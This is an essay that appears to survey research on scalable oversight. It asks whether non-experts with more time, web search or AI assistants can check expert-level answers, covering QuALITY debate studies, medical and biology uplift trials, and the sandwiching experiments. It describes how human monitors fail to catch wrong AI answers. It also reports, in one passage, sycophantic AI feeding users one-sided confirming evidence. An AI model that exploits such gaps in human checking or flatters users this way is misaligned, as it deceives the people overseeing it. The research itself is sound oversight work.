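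They also make reading seem to take more time than it does. Pang and colleagues' unhurried readers took less than an hour to answer and rate 20 questions, or under three minutes per question. A judge with five minutes for a single question spends more time on it but does worse. An evaluator has to read a text only once, however many questions she then answers about it. *SQuALITY* (2022), a collection of summaries of the same stories, took advantage of this by having its writers produce five summaries for each story they read. If an organisation sends every question about a long document to a different rater, each rater has to read the whole document or, more likely, will skim it.

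*JudgmentBench* (2026) asked people to evaluate answers to legal practice questions, some of which came with documents of more than 100 pages. It told evaluators to spend no more than 20 minutes on each evaluation, even if they felt they needed longer, and to skim or search the documents where that helped. At 300 words a page, an evaluator can read about a sixth of a 100-page document in 20 minutes. That may be enough for someone who knows where the problems in a contract usually are. But an evaluator can have all the training a question requires and still face an access gap, and an extra hour could make a large difference for her.

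### Whether a story can stand in for expertise

Researchers studied hurried readers of science fiction to learn about laypeople who supervise experts. The substitution is convenient because the researchers know the right answers, hardly anyone can know them without reading the story, and changing a time limit widens or narrows the knowledge gap. The gap between a layperson and a surgeon is different, because removing a time limit would not give the layperson a surgeon's expertise.

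That last fact is also the main objection. Someone who finds the right paragraph of a short story understands it, but someone without medical training may misread the right paragraph of a surgical journal, or not notice that it is the right one. In terms of the earlier arithmetic, the reader of a story has a small *b*, meaning she starts with few misunderstandings that would distort everything she reads. Her accuracy can approach an expert's within twenty minutes. In the same twenty minutes, a layperson with a larger *b* might get most of the way to her maximum accuracy, but that maximum would be much lower.

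Researchers who use QuALITY say much the same about their own work. Michael and colleagues, whose judges never see the story, write that privileged access to a text is only a limited kind of expertise gap, and that their results may not carry over to larger gaps in knowledge or to differences in reasoning skill. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) adds that access to information is only one way future models may be stronger than their supervisors. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) therefore tests the two kinds of gap separately. In some tasks the debaters have an article that the judge lacks, while in others the judge has all the same material but is a less capable model.

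However, QuALITY also tests interpretation, not only looking things up. Pang and colleagues classified 500 of its questions and found that 28% called for interpretation, for instance of a story's tone or of what its author meant to convey. Beth Barnes, who had run her own debates about a short story, wrote in a reply to Bowman's post that people often can't say why they believe a text implies something, because their belief rests on word choice, style and prior expectations, and they can't trace it to particular lines. On such questions, a reader who has finished the story knows something she can't pass on in three quotations. In that respect she does resemble an experienced doctor who can see that a patient is ill before she can explain how she can tell.

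*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) concludes that every stand-in for a capability gap has limits, and it combines several stand-ins. Its human judges lack expertise in the subject, it selects its AI models by their benchmark scores, and it measures the judges' accuracy before any debate begins. Measuring accuracy beforehand shows how large the gap is, but not how much of it reading would close. A researcher could find that out by giving non-experts the experts' sources and as much time as they want, then measuring the gap that remains. On QuALITY, readers who had the source text and as much time as they wanted were wrong on 6.5% of the questions. The sources for a question about surgery are scattered over many books and papers, which a non-expert would have to find before reading them.

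## Time to search the internet for an answer

Most non-experts would look for those books and papers with a search engine. In experiments, laypeople who search for the answer to an expert question usually gain little, even when they have hours. This suggests that they lack more than access to expert knowledge, since experts have put much of what they know online.

### Twelve minutes on a medical case

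Levine and Mehrotra (2021), in *Assessment of Diagnosis and Triage in Validated Case Vignettes Among Nonphysicians*, gave each of 5,000 American adults one of 48 patient descriptions, written in fewer than 50 simple words. The cases included viral illnesses and heart attacks. Participants listed the three most likely diagnoses and chose how urgently the patient needed care. They then searched the internet in any way they liked, for 12.1 minutes on average, and answered again.

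Before the search, 49.8% of participants had the right diagnosis among their three, and 54.0% did afterwards. A group of 21 primary care doctors, who did not use the internet, got 95.7% of the diagnoses right, so the search closed about 9% of the gap (4.2 of 45.9 percentage points). Accuracy on urgency did not improve, going from 74.5% before the search to 74.1% after it.

Diagnosis improved only slightly because searching spoiled some answers while correcting others. While searching, 9.6% of participants went from wrong to right and 5.4% went from right to wrong. About one in five of those who started out wrong found the right diagnosis, and about one in nine of those who started out right lost it. If every further 12 minutes of searching changed answers at these rates, accuracy would reach 57% after the second search and then rise slowly towards 64%, where new mistakes would cancel out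 new corrections. This isn't a forecast, since people who have already searched once are probably less likely to change their answers. But it shows how someone could keep searching indefinitely and never get close to a doctor's accuracy.

For the other 85% of participants, the search didn't change whether they were right. About 44% of all participants were right both times and 41% were wrong both times. Levine and Mehrotra suggest that many people looked for pages that supported their first idea. Participants' confidence was 3.8 on a five-point scale both before and after searching.

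Experience of illness was associated with larger differences in diagnostic accuracy than searching the internet was. After adjustment for age, income and other characteristics, people in poor health were 16 percentage points more likely to give a correct diagnosis than people in excellent health, perhaps because they had seen more doctors and heard more explanations.

The experiment had no group that only thought about the case again for 12 minutes, so rethinking may account for part of the 4-point gain. It also didn't test longer searches, though 12 minutes is about three times as long as people in earlier studies spent on similar searches about their own symptoms.

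### Replacing the search engine with a chatbot

A chatbot might remove the hard part of searching by answering questions in plain language. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,298 British adults and ten medical scenarios. The study randomly assigned people to one of three chatbots or to a control group that used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most meant a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's.

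The control group was better at naming a condition that could explain the symptoms. Chatbot users did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds were 1.76 times as high, which puts its success rate at a little under half. When participants chose between five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, they were right 43% of the time, with no significant difference between the groups.

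Users got far less out of the chatbots than the chatbots could provide. When the researchers gave the chatbots the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. These models date from 2024, and current ones would do better alone, but a better model won't necessarily help users who can't get the information they need out of it.

Laypeople's scores on urgency depend heavily on how many options they choose between. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) reviewed 19 studies of decisions about whether and where to seek care, in which laypeople's accuracy ranged from 47.3% to 62.4%. The 74% in Levine and Mehrotra's experiment is higher partly because they scored only whether people correctly separated cases needing care within a day from cases that could wait.

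### From ninety minutes to thirteen hours

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave non-experts much more time. They recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments and tested them on eight sets of computer-based tasks. Ten of them, most of whom had studied subjects such as English, film or psychology, worked through the written questions over two months. The other 47 had technical backgrounds, and each typically did one long programming task.

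For some tasks, participants had only ordinary internet search with AI summaries turned off, and for others they could also use several AI models. The ten people on the written questions alternated between the two conditions, while the researchers randomly assigned each programmer to one condition. Participants had up to 90 minutes per question for four of the sets and up to 4 to 13 hours per task for the rest.

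| Task set | Hours allowed | Internet only | With AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5 | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 1.5 | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark, one task | 5 | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark, another task | 5 | 0% | 0% |
| Long-Form Virology | 13 | 58.2% | 53.4% |

The internet-only group also scored lower than the group with AI models on the other four sets. Novices with AI models scored 25.3% on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test and 42.2% on LAB-Bench, both with 90 minutes per question, and 27.8% on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, with four hours per question. The fourth set, World Class Biology, allowed six hours per question.

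On the first two tests, experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except AI models and colleagues. They scored 22.2% on the virology test and 31.0% on the pathogen test. Novices with the internet scored at most a third as high, even though they had at least three times as long.

These percentages make everyone look worse than they were, because an answer counted only if the person picked out every true statement and no false one. Each question had between four and ten statements. If a person judges each statement independently, getting 5.1% of five-statement questions right takes only 55% accuracy on single statements, barely better than tossing a coin, while the experts' 22.2% takes 74%. With ten statements, the figures are 74% for novices and 86% for experts. The novices may therefore have known more than you would guess from 5.1%, but the experts were still well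 ahead.

The 5.1% figure is also imprecise. Two people attempted each of the 60 virology questions, so if one of the two had only the internet, the internet-only group got about three questions right. One more lucky answer would have raised its score to nearly 7%.

Every half hour, participants submitted their best guess and their confidence in it. Scores rose over time on most of the task sets for participants with AI models, but stayed largely flat for those with only the internet. Scale Labs, part of the company that led the study, reports that the advantage of having AI models often grew as people spent longer on a task.

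This is better evidence about time than a comparison of fast and slow workers, because it follows the same people through the same questions. Low pay per answer can't explain the flat scores, as it might for the hurried readers of short stories, because most people on the written questions earned an hourly wage with no bonus for speed or accuracy. But they could stop before the limit if they had made no real progress since the last half-hourly check, so the limits overstate how long they worked. The experiment can't show what would have happened if people who were stuck had been required to continue.

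They may also have stopped because they wrongly thought they had finished. People with only the internet scored about 35% when they said they were 100% confident.

The exception was the 13-hour task, where the internet-only group scored 58.2%, about the same as the group with AI models. Zhang and colleagues think this is because everyone received the key published paper at the start and had two hours to study it, so they had to interpret the paper but not find it. If so, the difficulty is partly an access gap, which the researchers had closed by providing the paper. The score isn't comparable with the 5.1% because this task gave credit for partly correct work and the participants had technical backgrounds. Still, the result suggests that some non-experts can do a lot with a long, difficult text once they know it is the right one.

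### How much the AI models added

Across all the sets, Zhang and colleagues estimate that access to AI models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, an increase to about three and a half times the original level. They describe novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is a ratio of odds. Novices with models beat the experts on the virology and pathogen tests, but the experts stayed ahead on the molecular biology test with a score of 32.5%.

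The models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. On the molecular biology test, the best model alone scored 49.2%, nearly twice as much as assisted novices, and on LAB-Bench it scored 60.5% to their 42.2%. The exception was Humanity's Last Exam, on which assisted novices scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. But a few participants had found some of those questions online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on that set early.

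These scores are for work on a computer and may not carry over to practical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a laboratory trial of 153 novices in which 5.2% of those with AI models and 6.6% of those with only the internet completed the whole workflow.

The biology result looks like the opposite of the medical one, where chatbot users did no better than people who searched, or did worse. One difference is that the biology participants could paste in a written question with its answer options, while the medical participants discussed a patient's symptoms with the model and had to decide which details to mention. In the biology study, 80.5% of those with models asked for a direct answer at least once. The biology participants also had newer models and could compare several.

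### When hours of searching do help

Long searches can succeed when the answer is hard to find but easy to understand. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) introduced 335 questions about obscure recent facts, on subjects including films, sport and earthquakes. A searcher has to combine clues from several web pages to answer each one. The researchers gave each question to three testers and threw it out if any of them solved it within 30 minutes.

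A separate group then tried to solve questions from this set using only web search. They had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up, and they solved 31%. They also solved 30% of the questions from an older test of the same type. They may have quickly found some answers that the three testers had missed, but they presumably found many others after the first half hour.

People with only the internet made some progress on these questions, while those in the biology study made almost none after their first guesses. The likely reason is that someone who finds the right page about a football match can read it and see that it fits the clues. Even so, people failed to solve more than two thirds of the questions, even after two hours or more on each. Finding the right page can take a long time, including for someone who would understand it immediately.

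### Where a search fails

To find an answer online, a person has to choose useful search terms, recognise a relevant page, understand it and combine it with other pages. A non-expert can fail at any of these steps. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *K-BrowseComp*, found that AI models failed at all of them when searching Korean websites. Some models started in an unhelpful direction, while others chose the wrong source, misread a table or failed to connect evidence from different pages.

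A non-expert first needs to know what to search for. A lawyer with the San Jose lease would search "exercise of an option takes effect on posting". A layperson might type "landlord never got my letter" and find advice about using registered mail next time. One of Zhang and colleagues' internet-only participants wrote that, without any background knowledge, the only way to begin was to dive in and sift through papers.

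Chatbot transcripts show this problem more clearly. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that in 16 of them the user's first message left out information the chatbot needed. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later. A doctor would have asked about the missing symptoms, but a patient may not know they matter.

Next, she has to recognise the right page among the results. The Virginia manual was the wrong page for the lease question, although it looked right. Users in the medical conversations also found this step hard. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, yet fewer than 34.5% of users' final answers included one. On average a chatbot suggested 2.21 conditions, of which 34.0% were correct, compared with 38.7% of the conditions in users' final answers. Users therefore chose among the suggestions only slightly better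 than chance.

Some training seems to make this much easier. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* describes a randomised trial with 68 medical students, most around their fourth year. Students with a language model put the right diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% in the control group. The cases and models differed from those in the study of laypeople, so training may not explain the whole difference. But a student who has heard of a disease can check whether a suggested diagnosis fits the patient, even if she would not have thought of it herself.

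Sometimes the right page isn't among the results, and then searching can do harm. *LiveBrowseComp* tested this on AI models by removing every document that supported the right answer from a searchable collection. From memory alone, the models got an average of 26.1% of the questions right in at least one of four attempts. When they searched the remaining documents, they got 6.2%, because the irrelevant documents led them away from answers they already knew. People may resist this better, but irrelevant results probably also misled some of the laypeople who gave up a correct diagnosis.

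A non-expert can't use a relevant page she doesn't understand. An internet-only participant in the biology study found the available sources far too complex, and another watched an entire video course to understand a single piece of software. Extra time helps when a non-expert uses it to learn the subject, because that reduces her misunderstanding, the *b* in the earlier arithmetic. But an afternoon-long course doesn't fit into a 90-minute limit, and she has to know which course she needs.

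Finally, she has to combine the information from different pages. The lease question takes three pieces of law, and someone who found and understood all three could still give the wrong answer if she didn't see which one prevailed. AI models also struggle with this. In the *LiveBrowseComp* experiments, when models retrieved a document that supported the right answer, they used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

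These failures compound. If a non-expert has a 70% chance of getting through each of the four steps, and the steps are independent, she reaches the right answer only 24% of the time. More time mainly helps with choosing search terms, because she can see when a search has returned nothing useful and try others. When she trusts the wrong page or misreads the right one, she usually can't tell. If unlimited time made the first step certain and left the others at 70%, she would succeed 34% of the time. For a question about a football match, where each of the later steps might work 95% of the time, the same improvement in the first step would raise her success rate from 60% to 86%.

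The probabilities are invented, but they show why the same two hours could add 26 points on one question and 10 on another. They also suggest that a proposed answer can help a non-expert by giving her words to search for, though she still has to recognise and understand what she finds. One internet-only participant in the biology study concentrated on the answer options instead of the problem, because ruling options out was easier than finding the right one from scratch.

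## Time to check an answer already seen

In the second of their two studies, Recchia and colleagues had non-experts check an AI system's answers. The participants scored no higher than they would have by accepting every answer, even though checking an answer ought to be a better use of twenty minutes than starting from nothing, because the answer gives a non-expert words to search for.

### The experiment

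Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in Britain who had already completed a miniature version of the task. Each person judged 48 two-option questions, twelve each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. The researchers adapted the law and surgery questions from specialist materials, rewording them and adding irrelevant details so that a Google search wouldn't turn up the originals. OpenAI's GPT-4 had correctly answered nine of the twelve questions in each subject. Participants knew only that it was right most of the time.

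Participants used a slider to show how likely they thought each option was to be correct, both before and after reading the AI's answer. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, recording their screens and avoiding chatbots, and set the slider again. A participant's answer counted as right if the final setting gave more than 50% to the correct option, and as half right if it gave exactly 50%.

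One question was which of two Lojban translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" was better. They differed in a single word, *klaku* or *krixa*. GPT-4 chose *klaku*, on the grounds that *krixa* means to scream. Anyone can check that in an online Lojban dictionary, which usually takes less time than checking a claim about surgery.

Half of the participants, chosen at random, also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people verify its answer. For the Lojban question, one of these research questions was about the exact meaning of *krixa*.

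Everyone earned $17.50 per question, or $840 in all. The first wave of 67 people could earn another $100 by summarising their reasoning. If they ran out of ideas before the 20 minutes were up, they had to spend the remaining time checking claims in the AI's answer. Recchia and colleagues came to think these terms were flawed and changed them for the second wave of 39 people, who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. They could stop early if more research seemed pointless, or continue past 20 minutes.

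### No better than accepting every answer

| | First wave | Second wave | Both waves |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer, then research | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| AI's answer and guidelines, then research | 72% | 75% | 73% |
| Accepting every AI answer | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The guidelines made no significant difference overall. People who had them did two points worse in the first wave, but a difference that small in one part of the sample is weak evidence that guidelines do harm.

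Accepting every answer is hard to beat because the AI's right answers outnumber its wrong ones by three to one. Suppose a checker rejects a share *r* of the right answers and a share *c* of the wrong ones. Her accuracy is 0.75(1 − *r*) + 0.25*c*, which is above 75% only if *c* is more than three times *r*. If she rejects one in ten of the right answers, she has to reject three in ten of the wrong ones to match 75%. If the AI were right 90% of the time, she would have to reject nine in ten of the wrong ones to match 90%.

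Recchia and colleagues also recruited ten people who researched the same questions without seeing any AI answers. They averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else, but their scores ranged from 50% to 90%. With so few people and such varied scores, their average is uncertain by about 9 points either way, so seeing the AI's answers may have raised or lowered the average score somewhat.

The difference in spread is more informative. Scores had a standard deviation of 12 points among the people without AI, compared with 4 points among those who saw the AI's answers and had no guidelines. People who mostly adopt the same answers end up with similar scores. Two of the ten unaided people also beat all 106 participants in the main experiment. If seeing the AI's answers made no difference, there would be less than a 1% chance that the top two of the 116 people would both come from that group of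 ten. The researchers didn't assign people to the unaided group at random, and they noticed the pattern only afterwards. But the pattern suggests that seeing the AI's answers raised the scores of some weaker participants and lowered the scores of some stronger ones.

### How research can inform and mislead at once

Among participants without guidelines, the research multiplied the odds they gave to the correct answer by 2.17 on average, compared with just after they read the AI's answer. But when the AI was wrong, the research made people more confident in its wrong answer.

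Both can be true because the AI was usually right. Suppose there are four questions and the AI answers three correctly. After reading its answers, a participant gives each one 2 to 1 odds of being right, a probability of 67%. Then she does her research.

| | AI right (three questions) | AI wrong (one question) |
|---|---|---|
| Odds on the AI's answer before research | 2 to 1 (67%) | 2 to 1 (67%) |
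| Odds on the AI's answer after research | 6 to 1 (86%) | 3 to 1 (75%) |
| Odds on the correct answer | multiplied by 3 | multiplied by 2/3 |

Recchia and colleagues averaged the logarithms of the odds, which amounts to multiplying the four changes in odds together and taking the fourth root. The product is 3 × 3 × 3 × 2/3 = 18, and its fourth root is 2.06, so the odds on the correct answer have roughly doubled on average, as in the experiment. But the participant has become more confident in the AI's mistake, and she still gets three of the four questions right.

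A rise in the average odds therefore isn't good evidence that checking works. Someone who did no research and tripled her odds on every AI answer would multiply her average odds on the correct answers by 1.73. A better measure is whether confidence rises more when the AI is right than when it is wrong, and in the experiment it did. From start to finish, people without guidelines raised their odds on the AI's answer by about twice as large a factor when it was right as when it was wrong (3 and 1.5 in the table). So the participants were learning something from their research, but it seldom turned them against a wrong answer.

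### Whether confirmation bias explains it

Recchia and colleagues attribute the result to confirmation bias. A wrong answer to a legal question may contain many true statements about the law, and a participant who confirms a few of them may then trust the conclusion too. Participants' summaries fit this account. One participant who had become more confident in a wrong answer wrote that nothing "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI", and concluded that the AI must be correct.

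That reasoning has some merit. Suppose the AI is right on 75 questions out of 100, and a checker finds an apparent contradiction in 5% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. When she finds none, her confidence in the answer should rise from 75% to 78%, so she will become slightly more confident in most of the wrong answers even if she is unbiased. But when she does find a contradiction, her confidence should drop to 43%. Her average confidence in the wrong answers should therefore fall from 75% to 71%.

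In general, someone who weighs evidence correctly becomes less confident in false claims on average, even if she becomes more confident in many of them. The participants became more confident on average, so they probably gave their research too much weight. They could have done so without favouring the AI, by overrating their own ability to spot errors. If the checker believes she would notice half of the AI's mistakes but actually notices a fifth, finding none raises her confidence to 85%.

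A one-sided sample of evidence may also mislead her. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to find a hidden rule about numbers from examples. When a chatbot supplied examples that fitted their current guess, they found the rule less often and became more confident than people who saw random examples of the true rule. Even a perfectly rational person would make this mistake if she didn't know that someone had selected the examples. A participant who searches for the terms in an AI's answer may unintentionally be selecting evidence in the same way.

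The web pages that participants searched may also have misled them. GPT-4 learned from similar text, so it may have been wrong on questions where most pages give a general rule and few mention the exception. Research on those questions would mislead people whether or not they had seen the AI's answer. Comparing people with and without AI on the twelve questions that GPT-4 got wrong would help separate this explanation from confirmation bias, though ten unaided people are too few for a precise comparison.

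Weak guidelines explain less. Experts who reviewed the guidelines for those twelve questions thought only 39% were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Even among the guidelines GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the figure was only 55%. That may be why the guidelines didn't help, but it can't explain why confidence in wrong answers grew to the same extent among people without guidelines.

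Low motivation doesn't explain the results well either. The second wave's bonus was worth about $500 to someone who got three quarters of the questions right, yet accuracy without guidelines was 74% in both waves, and confidence in wrong answers still rose. But the researchers changed several things at once and didn't assign people to waves at random, so they could have missed a small effect of the bonus.

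The bonus also did little to reward extra time. If another 20 minutes raised the chance of a correct answer by 10 percentage points, it would earn a participant $1.50 on average, when the first 20 minutes had earned her $17.50. Unsurprisingly, few people in the second wave went past 20 minutes, even though they were free to. We therefore can't tell from the experiment whether an hour would have been enough to uncover the AI's mistakes. Recchia and colleagues suggest that the topics were too specialised for people to overcome their lack of knowledge in the time they had. They call for experiments on whether more time improves or worsens judgment when the evaluator starts with the wrong belief.

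### Searching for evidence about false news

*Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) is a larger test of what happens when people look up a claim they have already seen. It reports five experiments in the United States using popular, recent news articles. Professional fact-checkers rated each article, and their most common rating was used as the official verdict. In two of the experiments, some people searched online before judging an article and others judged it without being asked to search. In the other three, people judged an article, searched, and judged it again.

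| Experiment | Design | Rise in belief, false or misleading articles | Rise in belief, true articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search or no search | 5.7 points | 7.2 points |
| 2 | Before and after a search | 7.1 points | 2.1 points |
| 3 | The same, months after publication | 6.6 points | 4.7 points |
| 4 | The same, on COVID-19 | 6.7 points | 3.0 points |
| 5 | Search or no search, with browser tracking | 10.7 points | 15 points |

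In every experiment, searching made people more likely to believe false articles. In the first, about 30% of people who hadn't been told to search believed them, and searching raised that share by roughly a fifth. In the second, 17.6% of those who had correctly called an article false called it true after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had believed it switched the other way.

Searching also tended to raise belief in true articles, although the small rises in the second and fourth experiments could be due to chance. In the first and fifth experiments, much as in Recchia and colleagues' study, people became more trusting of everything they checked, and somewhat more so when it was true. When people had judged an article before searching, the search raised their belief less if the article was true than if it was false. One reason may be that most people already believed the true articles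 from mainstream outlets, so their belief had less room to rise.

In the fifth experiment, Aslett and colleagues used a browser extension to record people's Google results. Searches about false articles returned at least one unreliable news site for 38% of people, compared with 15% for true articles. The rise in belief occurred mainly among people who got at least one link in ten to an unreliable site. Those who saw only very reliable sites were no more likely to believe a false article than people who hadn't searched. This is only a correlation, and people who search badly may also be more credulous.

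The words people typed strongly affected their results. About 9% of searches consisted of the article's headline or web address. When the article was false, 77% of these searches returned an unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. One false article claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine". None of the searches that included "famine" without "engineered" returned an unreliable site, but 63% of those with both words did. Reliable outlets had no reason to use the phrase, so searching for it mostly led to sites that repeated the story.

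Law and surgery have fewer publishers trying to deceive their readers than news does. The fact-checkers also often disagreed with one another, so some of the "false" news articles were debatable. But a checker who takes search terms from an AI's answer faces a similar problem. If the answer to the San Jose lease question relies on the receipt rule, searching for "option notice effective on receipt" will find pages that state that rule.

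Doing more searches of the same kind may not help. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, found that narrow search terms limit how far people change their beliefs, and that prompting people to correct for this has little effect. According to Tulane University, where Leung teaches, asking people to do more searches also did little. A search engine or chatbot that returned broader results, whatever the person had typed, did help. An extra hour may therefore help a checker less than a search tool that returns pages she wouldn't have thought to look for.

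### Seven seconds and then as long as you like

Experiments in which people only think about a claim, without looking anything up, suggest the opposite. In *Fake news, fast and slow*, Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020) showed each of about 1,000 Americans 16 headlines taken from social media, half of them true and half false. Some participants judged each headline twice. They first had seven seconds to decide whether it was accurate, while remembering a pattern of five dots. They then saw the headline again, without the dots or the time limit, and could change their answer. Another group answered once, with no time limit.

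In Bago and colleagues' statistical model, deliberating after a hurried first answer reduced the odds that someone would accept a false headline by about a third, and the odds for a true headline by about 2%. The improvement was just as large for headlines that suited people's politics as for headlines that didn't. People who answered only once, without pressure, were also better at telling true headlines from false ones than the others were on their first answers.

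People were both faster and more distracted when they gave their first answers than when they gave their final ones, so this experiment can't isolate the effect of time. A smartphone study, *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment*, supports the idea that time matters. Participants rated real headlines throughout the day, sometimes with a seven-second limit. The limit made false news seem more accurate but didn't affect ratings of true news.

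These results don't contradict Aslett and colleagues'. People in the searching experiments could already think about an article for as long as they wished, so the experiments measured the effect of searching in addition to thinking. The same person could judge a headline more accurately after thinking about it for half a minute, then less accurately after searching for ten minutes.

Thinking helps when people already know enough to see that a claim is wrong. The review *Determinants of individuals' belief in fake news* cites evidence that how much analytical people outperform others depends on a headline's plausibility, apparently because analytical people treat extreme implausibility as a warning sign. An ordinary reader can reject some headlines as absurd once she stops to consider them. A wrong answer about contract law or surgery rarely looks absurd to a layperson, because she doesn't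 know what a right answer looks like. She has to spend the extra time finding new evidence, and she usually bases her search on the answer she is trying to check.

### What the checker reads

People can still check an answer they have already seen if they then read something independent of it. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, had people check short AI answers about three articles on threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. About 30% of the answers were wrong. Everyone saw the answers, but the researchers randomly varied whether people could check them against the full article, the three paragraphs most relevant to the answer, or an explanation written by a language model that had been asked to justify the answer.

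Reading the three paragraphs or the AI's explanation took less time than reading the full article. People with the three paragraphs judged the answers about as accurately as people with the whole text, while those with the AI's explanation caught fewer errors. Early signs suggested that people overrelied on the explanation more when the answers were complex. Irons and colleagues suggest that the full source may be better for complex answers, despite the extra time.

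Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, found a similar difference at Google DeepMind when online workers checked factual sentences written by Google's Gemini models. A separate AI fact-checker rated the same sentences with 87.7% accuracy. Jain and colleagues kept its ratings where it was confident and gave the other sentences to people. This raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when the people could also see the evidence the AI had found. When they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence as well, they relied on it too much. Unaided workers spent less than two and a half minutes on each sentence, so a good selection of evidence can help even someone with little time.

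Merely seeing candidate answers may cause some of the harm. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence, 76 of which it got wrong. Showing people the model's top two answers made them more accurate when the model was right but gave no meaningful benefit when it was wrong. People who instead solved smaller parts of a problem, without seeing the model's answers, didn't show this pattern.

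An evaluator can't always avoid seeing the answer, since judging it may be her whole job. She can still try the question herself first, or search for the facts of the case before she searches for the AI's reasons. With the lease, she would start by searching "California lease option notice lost in mail" instead of the rule in the AI's answer, so her search would at least include the state whose law decides the case.

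## Longer conversations with an AI assistant

Someone who doubts an AI assistant's answer can also ask the assistant more questions. With the San Jose lease, she could ask what an option contract is, or whether California has its own rule about lost letters. People with an assistant usually answer more accurately than people on their own, but it is much less clear that the improvement comes from longer conversations.

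### The first sandwiching experiment

Bowman and colleagues ran the first sandwiching experiment in 2022. Their assistant was a 52-billion-parameter language model, which newer systems have long since surpassed. Participants saw a multiple-choice question beside a chat window. The assistant didn't receive the question automatically, so participants had to decide what to tell it. A reset button cleared the assistant's memory but left the old messages on screen.

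Participants answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it. The MMLU exam questions had no time limit. For the QuALITY questions, the assistant had the full story and participants had five minutes.

| | MMLU, no time limit | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
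| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (earlier estimates) | 90% | 93.5% |

The best method for using the model alone had it write out its reasoning 20 times, then had a second model, trained on human preferences, pick the version to use. People with the assistant scored about 10 points higher. They closed 55% of the gap between unaided people and experts on MMLU, and 63% on QuALITY. The QuALITY participants had five minutes with or without the assistant, so it gave them more than half the benefit of reading the whole story without any extra time.

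These scores leave out the MMLU participant who scored 84% alone and a QuALITY participant who scored 89% alone. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that excluding the strongest person from each group makes it harder to see when an assistant fails to help. Because only 100 questions were sampled, the 75.4% has a standard error of up to 4 points, so the lead over the model is probably real but could be much smaller or larger than 10 points.

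Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which a real supervisor would not, and this let them learn how to question the assistant effectively. The feedback may not have mattered much, since accuracy with the assistant rose by only 0.7 points between the first and second halves of the work. However, participants could have learned most of what they needed from the first few questions.

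The assistant raised confidence as well as accuracy. On MMLU, average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, so people who had been slightly underconfident became slightly overconfident, and their calibration error rose from 6 points to 12. On QuALITY, calibration error fell from 17 points to 7. One likely reason is that QuALITY participants could check the assistant's claims against the story.

### How participants questioned the assistant

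Participants wrote in their notes that, on the exam questions, they came to trust the assistant on single facts but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Many asked for facts and definitions before asking the question itself, and one wrote that this kept them from being primed to believe a false answer.

In one conversation, the question was about a deed that barred later owners from dividing farmland into lots of under two acres. The participant had to say whether this was an easement, an affirmative covenant, a covenant for quiet enjoyment or a negative covenant. The participant first asked without listing the options, and the assistant called it a restrictive covenant, which wasn't one of them. After a reset, the participant asked what three of the options meant and learned that a negative covenant is a promise not to do something. After another reset, the participant asked the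 full question, and the assistant chose "negative covenant". By then the participant knew enough to see why that was right.

Another tactic was to turn each option into a separate true-or-false question and reset the conversation after each one, because the assistant tended to stick to its earlier mistakes. If its answers then contradicted each other, the participant knew that at least one was wrong.

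Participants reset the conversation 2.0 times per question on MMLU but only 0.1 times on QuALITY, perhaps because of QuALITY's five-minute limit. On QuALITY, they instead asked the assistant for a quotation and looked for it in the story, or searched the story for a distinctive term from the assistant's answer, such as "radium gun". These checks are quick and provide better evidence than a second answer from the same model.

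Resetting the conversation may not help when the model has learned something false. One participant was asked which leadership style got the most work out of people in a 1939 experiment. The correct answer was authoritarian. The participant asked the assistant about the experiment in general, then reset the conversation and asked whether laissez-faire leadership had produced the most work. The assistant said no, democratic leadership had. After another reset, it also rejected authoritarian leadership, and the participant wrongly chose democratic leadership.

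Asking again averages out the assistant's random errors (*s* in the earlier arithmetic) but does not remove a shared error like *b*. Ten more resets would probably have made this participant more confident in the wrong answer.

### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

Recchia and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation for the MMLU result. A participant could answer the questions she knew and accept the assistant's answers to the rest. She would then score higher than either she or the model would alone, without judging any of its arguments.

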